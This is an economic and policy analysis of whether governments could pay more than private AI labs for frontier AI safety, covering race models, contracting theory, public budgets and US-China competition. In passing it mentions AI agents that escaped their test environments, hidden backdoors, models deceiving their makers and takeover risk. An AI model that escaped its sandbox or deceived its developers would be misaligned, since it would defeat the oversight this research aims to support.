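OpenAI has since described the slowdown as lasting. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow its releases. It has also proposed rules that would require all leading labs to prove their safeguards before passing agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company reasons that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and that its own pause hurt it competitively.

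Anthropic announced on November 30 that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had postponed its latest model by six weeks so that researchers could improve the model's protections against misuse and unauthorized hacking. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said he might extend the delay if safety work was unsatisfactory by January. The company also limited employees' use of the model and planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train their successors.

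The limits on internal use would set a developer back more, because they may also slow work on the next model. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, six weeks of lost progress would equal about 1.6 points, more than Anthropic's lead after GPT-6.2 Astra appeared.

Taken literally, the race model can't explain these delays. When the lead is zero and enmity is above zero, the formula gives a safety level of zero, yet both companies accepted delays when their best public models were about level. Perhaps each believed that its unreleased work was further ahead. The forces that the model omits (customers, governments, reputation and the convictions of the people in charge) probably also led to some of the safety. However, outsiders can't infer a safety level from weeks of delay, because a company can delay a model and still release it with a risk that most people would reject.

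### Competing to be safer

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the "Race to the Top", a theory of why a company might bear the cost of safety in a competitive market. In this theory, a leading company adopts a responsible practice and gains employees or customers because of it, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. Whenever a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

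Skilled researchers are scarce, so this mechanism is plausible, and two cases offer some support for it. After Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months. In autumn 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and a White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. In the second case, though, a government was helping to spread the practice. Companies can also imitate each other's exceptions, and by early 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had tied some of their safety requirements to the conduct of rivals.

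Amodei admits that there is a tension in the strategy, because it works best for the company in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though he is not a neutral source on that point. He also accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real" and wants legislation to pace frontier AI development, which implies that he doesn't think competition for talent and customers is enough.

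Some of the people this competition is supposed to attract have left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies.

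A few resignations can't establish how careful a company is, and people who are satisfied with their employer rarely make news. But Coxon and Robinson saw the work from inside, which customers and most recruits can't do. Their criticism is a problem for the race to the top because the race rewards companies only for what outsiders can see. A company can win recruits with a published policy or an embedded evaluator while neglecting a less visible test.

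Departures also pressure the companies through the same market for talent. Siddiqui links OpenAI's more cautious attitude in September to the resignations, former researchers' warnings and the disclosures about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs, which antitrust law may complicate. If all the concerned employees took Bengio's advice and left, they would send a strong signal once, but the companies would have fewer people who cared enough to object.

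So developers do compete on safety, and this competition seems to work best after a public failure. Customers, staff and politicians could all see the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. They put much less pressure on developers over a danger that has not yet caused an incident, and for the worst dangers, pressure that comes after the first incident could be too late.

### How much safety a lead can buy

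Private developers can make some sacrifices for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up sales and research time in 2026, though no law forced either of them to wait. Developers can give up roughly as much as their lead over competitors allows, and Anthropic promises something close to that in its own policy.

A company's lead over its competitors is only a rough guide to how long it can delay a model for safety. The lead includes unreleased models, so outsiders can't measure it, and the company may misjudge it too. A company can delay somewhat longer than its lead if customers or politicians would punish it for rushing, or if it lacks the computing power to sell a new model anyway. It may delay less than its lead allows if investors want the revenue or its executives think the danger is small.

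The delays so far have been short enough for a company to recover from. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic won't stand alone and watch competitors pass it, and that he hopes the pause will nudge those competitors to call for a wider halt. Six weeks of work on misuse classifiers is compatible with that position. If researchers needed two years to find out whether a future model was deceiving them, a company that waited for the answer would lose its place at the frontier, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to do that alone.

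## What would let a state pay more than a company?

A government has no shareholders and can keep funding work that earns nothing, so it could wait two years to learn whether a model was deceiving its makers. It may also plan further ahead than a company, answer for harm to the whole public, stop rival domestic developers and combine their computing power. Each advantage increases what a government can spend on safety, though it could use the same money and power to develop AI faster.

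### Money that doesn't have to earn a return

If investors require a return of 10 percent a year, a company that ties up $1 billion in safety work for two years has to earn $1.21 billion from it. A government must tax or borrow to raise the same sum, but it usually borrows at a lower rate, and nobody expects the research to bring in revenue. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, made a similar case in 2024 for "public AI", meaning AI that the government builds and runs. Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* quotes the group's argument that public researchers could work on poverty or disease without having to commercialize the results.

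Private investors can be patient too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that four of the five technology companies spending most on AI infrastructure had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on buildings, chips and other investments than their operations brought in. Investors accept this because they hope for growth, which a safety delay doesn't offer. Their patience can also run out quickly. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending.

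A public agency is less exposed to such a day. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to explain why state firms in socialist economies kept operating at a loss. An organization has a soft budget constraint if it expects the state to cover its losses, and a hard one if it must live within its income or shut down. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, note that economists also apply the idea to market economies.

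A soft budget permits both patience and waste because the government will keep funding a project that needs more money. Suppose an agency has spent $10 billion on a project and needs another $10 billion to finish it. If the finished project will be worth $15 billion to the public, the government gains by paying the second bill, since it can't recover the first $10 billion. But the whole project costs $20 billion, so the agency should never have started it. Managers who expect the government to provide the extra money have reason to propose such projects anyway and to understate the cost.

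Now suppose the finished project will be worth $25 billion. A government that always refused the second payment would discourage the wasteful project but also end this good one. The good project might be a slow study of deception in AI models, and the bad one a testing program that never produces a conclusive result. Officials who can't judge the research will struggle to tell the two apart, because both agencies will ask for more money and more time.

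A company can have a soft budget too, if it is so large that the government would fear its collapse. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Fortune that a downturn among the technology giants could spread through the wider economy. A government that rescued them would pay for their losses without having had any say in how careful they were.

### Distant harms and harm to strangers

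A longer horizon can make a precaution worth much more. Suppose a safety measure would prevent $1 billion of damage in 20 years. A company whose investors require 10 percent a year should pay at most $149 million for it today, even if all the damage would fall on the company. A government that discounts the future at 2 percent a year could justify paying $673 million.

Governments don't always plan as far ahead as they could. A ten-year safety program in the United States would have to survive at least two presidential elections and ten annual budgets. Even the military can't count on steady funding. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that fiscal 2025 was the first year the armed forces spent entirely under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely extends the previous year's funding.

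Responsibility for the public is a stronger reason to expect a state to pay more. A precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to the public. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that in the disaster, so the precaution is worth at most $1 billion to its owners. If it costs $5 billion, a government acting for the public will pay for it, but the company will not.

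The officials who make that decision don't pay the trillion dollars either. They may lose an election or a job, but they may also have left office before the disaster happens. A national government also has less reason to count harm to foreigners than harm to its own citizens. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so even a US government that served its citizens perfectly could undervalue protection against a global disaster.

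### One project in place of several

A state could end competition between domestic developers and pool their computing power. Suppose three developers each have 100 units of computing power, and each uses 90 to train a model and 10 for safety research. A merged project would have 300 units. It could train one model with 90 units and use the remaining 210 for safety research, seven times the three developers' combined total. It could instead keep the old proportions, using 270 units to train a much larger model and 30 for safety research.

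Real developers also use much of their computing to serve customers, whom the merged project would have to cut off or keep serving. Still, the savings could be large, because one team can do the safety research that three would otherwise duplicate.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count the centralized ability to implement safeguards as one of the main benefits of a US national project. They also expect such a project to limit the spread of dangerous models, and they rate its risk of misuse as low, whereas they rate that risk as high if private companies are only lightly regulated. But they rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, because they think nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people, and centralizing development does not change that. These ratings are their own judgments, and their employer, the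 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers an international halt.

A single project also loses the check that rivals provide, since they sometimes find faults or invent safeguards that one team would miss. A government could keep that check by funding two teams and having each test the other's models, though it would give up some of the savings.

### When a contract can't describe safety

A government that wants careful work can do it in-house or pay a company to do it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents an economic model of this choice, with prisons as the main example. In the model, a contract covers the basic service but can't cover every situation. Whoever owns the facility decides what to do in the situations it leaves out.

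The manager of the facility can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cost cutting saves c(e) but does damage b(e) to quality. Improvements add β(i), after their own expense. The government can see the damage but couldn't prove it in court, so no contract can forbid it. The net gain to society is

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

Society does best when one more unit of either effort brings exactly one more unit of benefit. This means c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1, where c′, b′ and β′ are the changes in c, b and β per unit of extra effort.

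A private contractor can cut costs without permission. It keeps the savings while the government bears the damage, so it cuts too far, stopping only when the marginal saving equals the marginal cost of its effort (c′ = 1). To be paid for an improvement in quality, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and the two split the gain equally. Because it receives only half the gain, it stops improving quality too early, when half the marginal gain equals the marginal cost of its effort (β′/2 = 1).

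A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The two bargain over the savings minus the damage, so the manager has to take the damage into account. But the manager receives only λ/2 of the gain, where λ is the share of an idea's value that the government can't obtain without that manager. The conditions become

(λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1

When λ is small, the government can take the idea and replace the manager, who then has little reason to try anything new.

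A numerical example shows how the balance changes. Let c(e) = 4√e and β(i) = 4√i, and suppose that each dollar of savings does a fixed amount of damage. The net gain to society is then:

| Damage per dollar saved | Private contractor | Public manager, λ = 1 | Public manager, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 50 cents | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 90 cents | −0.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Public provision is better when each dollar saved causes more than about 33 cents of damage if λ is 1, or more than about 63 cents if λ is 0.5.

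Hart and colleagues found suggestive evidence in prisons. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The prisons may have recorded injuries differently, and three prisons are a tiny sample. In New Jersey, the company ESMOR won a contract to run a detention center with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired former warehouse guards, who ran away when a riot broke out in 1995. ESMOR also broke explicit training requirements that the immigration service failed to enforce, so a government can buy poor quality even when the contract is clear.

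AI safety fits the model well in one respect. A contract can require a developer to run a list of tests, but it can't easily require the developer to find a fault that nobody has thought of, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The developer could cut short the search for unknown faults, pass every required test and keep the savings. The damage from a serious missed fault would far exceed those savings.

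Paying contractors for whatever they spend would remove the reward for cutting costs. American hospitals were long paid this way, and Hart and colleagues note that it proved extremely expensive. Paying an AI developer this way would also give it a soft budget without making it better at finding faults.

The need for new ideas favors private developers. Anthropic sharply reduced the cost of its classifiers within about a year, and safety researchers will need many more such improvements. Hart and colleagues conclude that public provision is clearly better only if innovation matters little or public employees have incentives about as strong as private ones. Innovation obviously matters in AI, so the case for public provision depends on incentives. Leading researchers are hard to replace, which should strengthen their incentives (a higher λ), but only if public pay rules let them benefit from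 being hard to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* traces the weak incentives of government managers to their softer budgets. If that is right, the soft budget that lets an agency wait also makes it less inventive.

Hart and colleagues favor private suppliers for weapons, because a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is very important. They favor public control of the armed forces, because the owners of a private army could threaten the government in a crisis. The state can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a private army to break its contract before dismissing it. Today's chatbots are more like the weapons, but the case for public control would be stronger for a system that could run much of a country's research or defense, because it would be more like an army.

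This all assumes that the government wants quality. In the basic model, the official in charge values what society values, except for the manager's own interests. When Hart and colleagues relax this assumption, a corrupt politician privatizes too much, because a private owner can pay a larger bribe, while a politician who trades jobs for votes keeps too much work in-house. With AI, even an honest government might care more about speed than safety. Public managers who wanted to shorten a test would then need approval from someone who sees little harm in it. They might still cut less than a contractor would, since they keep less of the savings, but the government could order them to hurry.

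### Is the state richer?

The claim that governments have greater resources than companies needs more defense than it once did. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, these plans total as much as $740 billion.

The Senate committee recommends $1,072.7 billion for defense in fiscal 2027, which it puts at 3.22 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. This implies a GDP of about $33.3 trillion, which allows a rough comparison:

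| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed US defense bill, fiscal 2027 | $1,073 billion | 3.2% |
| Capital spending of the four companies, 2026 | Up to $740 billion | 2.2% |
| Federal research and development, typical recent year | About $200 billion | 0.6% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, at the peak share of GDP | About $133 billion in today's economy | 0.4% |
| Genesis Mission, commitments by July 2026 | Over $5 billion | 0.02% |

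At their peaks, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon program each took less than a fifth of the share of the economy that the four companies now plan to spend. The shares for the two programs come from the Congressional Research Service.

The defense figure comes from a committee's draft, not enacted law, and it leaves out nuclear weapons and military construction. Little of the money is free for a new purpose. For example, *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members and their families. The corporate figure covers construction around the world, including Amazon's warehouses, and much of the companies' computing serves ordinary cloud customers, so a public project wouldn't need to match all of that spending to train a frontier model.

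The Genesis Mission is the Department of Energy's program to speed up scientific research with AI. Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The four companies spend that much in about two and a half days. By October the program had 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). The newest awards included $159 million for larger projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

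Even this sum may not all be new money. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that the program's head, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The money is also meant to speed up science rather than to make frontier models safer.

A government's past appropriations are a poor guide to how much it could raise. In the United States, a tax increase equal to 1 percent of GDP would raise about $333 billion a year, and during the Second World War the country spent more than a third of its GDP on defense. Borrowing could raise large sums faster, although the federal government already pays close to $1 trillion a year in interest. The United States could therefore outspend the four companies if Congress and voters supported it. They have shown no sign of doing so, and in a January 2026 memo the Pentagon planned to rely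 on private capital.

Paying only for safety would cost a state much less than replacing the private developers, because replacing them would also mean paying for chips, data centers and staff. If safety measures added a fifth to everything the four companies plan to spend, as OpenAI's new monitoring does to its computing costs, the extra cost would be $148 billion, or 0.44 percent of GDP. That is slightly more than the share the United States spent on Apollo at its peak. If the state took over existing companies, the Constitution would also require it to compensate their owners.

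Other governments have also committed less than they could spend. China announced a state-backed fund in 2025 that aims to raise 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years for several technologies, including AI. Its government can also direct state banks and state-owned firms, so it could mobilize more than its official budget shows. The European Union's InvestAI plan aims for €200 billion, but most of that is supposed to come from private investors. The EU has no general power to tax and depends on its member states for most of its budget. Britain can set its own taxes and borrowing, but its 2025 spending review gave its AI plan only £2 billion over several years. None of these sums comes close to what the four American companies spend in a year. A British or European project would also have to buy most of its advanced chips from abroad.

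### What money can't easily buy

Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and has experience with government supercomputing, thinks staff would be the biggest obstacle to public AI. In response to the hope expressed in the Vanderbilt report for "more affordable mission-driven staff", Lockwood says that no such people exist in AI because the leading companies pay too well, and that an agency would also need a compelling mission and a workplace that suits its best performers. Lockwood's critique is a set of annotations and disclaims expertise in both AI and policy, but the complaint about hiring is plausible. Most federal salaries can't exceed about $200,000, a small fraction of what a leading AI researcher can earn.

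Congress can make exceptions to federal pay limits, as it has for some medical researchers and financial regulators. Paying a thousand researchers $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, less than 0.3 percent of the four companies' capital spending. The harder problem is political, since each researcher would earn five times the president's salary. One way around it is to employ them through a contractor. UT-Battelle, a private company, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, and its staff are not civil servants. High pay still wouldn't create more experts, so a public lab that hired them all would leave fewer people outside it to check its work.

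Slow administration could use up the time that a state's money buys. The Senate committee's bill covers the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026, but it was still a draft in November. The committee complains about "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies". Developers replace their best models within months, so an agency that needs a year to buy a new kind of monitoring system might install it on a model that is no longer in use.

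The state would also depend on private suppliers. Lockwood points out that the national laboratories buy their supercomputers from companies such as IBM and HPE, and considers this a success that the Vanderbilt report ignored. For frontier AI, the state would depend on private companies even more, because they design the chips, own the largest data centers and know how to train the models. A supplier that disliked a safety condition could sell to someone else.

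The Defense Production Act gives the US government a way to address that last problem. Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them before other orders. The act legally protects companies that break other contracts to comply. Title III lets the government pay for new production through loans, purchases and promises to buy. Title VII lets it demand information, a power President Biden used to obtain safety-test results. The Trump administration used the act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators.

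With these powers, the state could get chips ahead of other buyers or reserve a data center for safety research. The act is a weaker basis for Ackerman's proposal to take over a company, because its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. It also can't force an engineer to stay in a job. Under a compelled contract, as under a voluntary one, a company can deliver the computing hours and test reports the order specifies while assigning its best people to other work. The act lets the president choose the contract's purpose, which could be more testing or getting a model sooner.

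## Does competition between states bring the same pressure back?

A president deciding whether to delay a model for more testing will probably be thinking about China. A government can stop its own companies from racing one another by merging them or binding them all to the same rules, but it can't do this to a foreign developer. A government may also fear a foreign rival more than a company fears a competitor, because losing could leave the country militarily weaker.

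### Swapping one race for another

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of competition. When rivals can see each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of s = min(1, lead/enmity). The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure lead or enmity in a real race.

Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of its closest domestic rival and enmity between them is 0.4. The government then merges the American developers into one national project, which races against a Chinese one. Enmity between the two projects is 1, so losing would be as bad as a disaster.

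| Race | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between American companies | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| National project with a long foreign lead | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| National project with a short foreign lead | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The merger improves safety if the national project's lead over foreign rivals is 0.4, but reduces it if the lead is 0.2, even though that is twice the company's old lead. State control therefore makes the leader safer only if it raises the ratio of lead to enmity. At an enmity of 1, the national project needs a lead above 0.25 to be safer than the company was.

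The company would have faced the Chinese project before the merger too, which this comparison ignores. A leader with two followers must choose a safety level low enough to keep both behind. If the Chinese project already limited the company to a safety level of 0.2, the merger itself does not reduce safety.

The merger does lower safety if it shortens the foreign lead or increases the follower's enmity. The follower's enmity matters most because the follower decides whether to cut safety and overtake. Suppose the foreign lead is 0.2, and Beijing's enmity is 0.6 toward an American company but 1 toward a project run by the American government. Before the merger, competition from the Chinese project limited the company's safety to 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, but domestic rivalry kept it lower, at 0.25. After the merger, the foreign limit falls to 0.2, which is below the level that domestic rivalry had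 allowed.

### What a merger does to the lead

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025) examines how the merger might change the American lead. A single project could combine all the computing power and train its models faster. This could reduce racing, because a country with a larger early lead can slow down later without being overtaken, when AI is passing from human level to superintelligence and safety work is most valuable.

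China might respond to an American merger by merging its own developers. Suppose the United States is 36 months from AGI and China is 42 months away, so the lead is six months. If an American merger speeds up work by half, the United States needs 24 months and the lead grows to 18. But if China also speeds up by half, it needs 28 months, and the lead shrinks to four. When both countries accelerate equally, the lead shrinks in proportion, but a six-month safety study doesn't get any shorter.

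Forethought lists other ways a merger could shorten the lead. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The merger could also make a pause politically harder. If Congress had paid for a project to beat China, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, the project's managers would struggle to explain why they were stopping.

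A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights. A single project with help from the intelligence agencies should be easier to defend than several, but it would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might begin before its defenses were ready.

Forethought's best guess is that racing between the United States and China would intensify, and that centralizing would not significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It says it could be wrong, because China may lack the computing power to respond or the American merger may go unusually smoothly. Forethought calls its note rough and opposes a merger mainly because it would concentrate power.

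A government can estimate the possible gain from pooling computing power more easily than it can predict China's reaction, so it may give that gain too much weight in its plans. A shortage of advanced chips would limit how far China could accelerate, but China could pool whatever chips it has, as the United States could.

### Spending the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more hopeful about a state project in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects the move to superintelligence to require difficult pauses, perhaps a delay of six months "in the middle of the intelligence explosion", the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. He thinks only a country with a healthy lead could pause. With a lead of two months, he writes, the United States would have "no margin at all for safety",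 while a lead of two years would let it use part of that time for safety.

In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, he explains why the government has to be involved. Private developers could use the national lead for safety only if they all agreed to slow down. Suppose the United States is 24 months ahead of China, but its leading company is only one month ahead of the next. The company can wait one month before a domestic rival passes it, while a national project could wait up to 24. State control has this advantage even if officials are no wiser than executives.

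Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up, because he expects the situation to change every week. He imagines officials who want to delay the next training run by three months because of worrying results in their alignment tests, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at such decisions, but thinks startups would be a worse choice.

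His argument contains a tension. He thinks a lead of only months could be militarily decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons. If so, officials would find it very hard to give up those months for safety, and China would have good reason to take risks to catch up. The Pentagon has already called moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The measures he recommends to build the lead, including trillions of dollars in public money and a secure site for the researchers, would also show Beijing how much Washington thought was at stake.

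Researchers disagree about how decisive winning the race to AGI would be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of views from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The attacker couldn't test such a complex operation, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. On this view, the country that comes second keeps its deterrent, so it has less to fear from losing and the leader can take more safety measures.

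Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to disarm it might attack first. Fearon's argument therefore reduces the danger only if officials in Washington and Beijing accept it.

A two-year lead might also help less than it seems to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three American laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that limits their research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1 percent. Most of the improvement comes from safety knowledge having more time to accumulate.

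A single national project could in principle choose the slower pace, but it would finish 51 months later. A Chinese developer that was less than 51 months behind and kept racing would finish first, and 51 months is more than twice the lead that Aschenbrenner considers healthy. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario rather than an estimate, and a shorter delay would bring part of the benefit. Still, much of the safety that a government could gain by ending domestic competition may depend on what China does.

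Events have not followed Aschenbrenner's plan so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions, found that most of his technological forecasts were holding up by May 2026. But American laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports.

### A larger lead is not always safer

In the simple formula, any increase in the lead raises safety until safety reaches 1. More detailed models of races between states show when a larger lead does not raise safety.

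Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. As in the earlier model, each state's performance is its capability minus its safety level. But the better performer doesn't always win. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably better performance wins it. With a performance advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 98 percent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches min(1, lead/enmity).

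Races between states are usually safer when the outcome depends more on luck, because a state then gains less by cutting safety. This suggests that governments will be more careful while nobody knows how to build a powerful system, and will take more risks once the method is clear.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the earlier finding that knowing a rival's capability adds to the danger. States may relax if they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners if they learn they are level. In one of their simulations, public information made the race safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the United States hurried to build more. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had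 four.

States take even less care if the loser of the race can also cause the disaster, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This applies well to AI, since a Chinese project could lose control of a dangerous system even if an American one had finished first.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a lead can be dangerous. Their model runs over many periods, and in each one a state may learn more about the technology. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is between 0 and −1 and is lower when enmity is greater, and a disaster gives both states −1.

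The greatest danger can come from a capable but frustrated follower. If the follower badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology has a decent chance of success, it will gamble, because it expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk and may become more careful. A follower that is very far behind tends to give up. So a merger that turned a narrow American lead into a moderate one could make China take more risks, while a very long lead might not. Lower enmity never increases the minimum risk of disaster in this model.

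In the same model, government-funded safety research could make a disaster more likely. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is ahead. Research that reduced the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would stop waiting. Further improvements would lower it again. The effect is weaker at high enmity, where states are more likely to deploy the dangerous version anyway.

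### When a state would rather wait

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, winning is worth 1 and a disaster 0, so a state can lose no more in a disaster than the value of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the loss from a disaster, C, exceed that value. In their model, two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

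Suppose, as a simplification, that a state is certain to win the race unless a catastrophe happens, and that the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which falls below zero once C is above about 5.7. A government that believed human extinction was possible would put C far higher, and would prefer a mutual pause even if it expected to win.

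But a pause by one state doesn't protect it from a catastrophe that its rival causes. Roussel and colleagues find that, depending on conditions, both states pause, both race, or either outcome is stable and the result depends on trust. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake a more careful opponent. A national project that used its lead as Aschenbrenner recommends could give its rival this chance. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the fourth case doesn't help that campaign.

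*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Raising the maximum risk they personally faced from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often they chose unsafe development. The best predictor of a player's choice was what the opponent had done in the previous round. Players risk much less than governments do, and governments have time to deliberate. But if officials behave at all similarly, convincing them that AI is dangerous may achieve little unless they can also see their rival being careful.

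### China's power and China's intentions

China is the obvious test of whether a powerful state will choose safety. Its government can certainly impose costs on companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest stock-market debut in history. Since 2023, developers of public AI services that could influence opinion have had to submit to a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so the state has much more control over releases than over training or internal use. Controlling political content has also been a major aim of the rules.

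Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences that China has "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. That record counts against an assumption that Emery-Xu and colleagues explore, that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. In their model, a democracy that faces a less careful autocracy lowers its own safety, so American officials who underestimate Chinese caution could cut safety needlessly. But airlines and power plants have had decades to learn from accidents, and neither gives a country the kind of advantage that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence.

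According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China's public statements and conduct don't clearly suggest that it is racing toward superintelligence. The paper adds that the United States hasn't been consistent either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China might still feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that a race is under way.

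Beijing now describes the danger in stronger terms. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. A new government safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

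Later that month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slower development, though, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

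The planning agency announced future laws and standards, so it is too early to expect much change in how developers work. The developers still talk openly about the kind of AI that Qiushi warned about. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "a very plain idea". A government that can stop a share sale at two days' notice could presumably delay these projects. For now, the evidence that China would give up much for safety consists mostly of statements.

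### What an agreement would change

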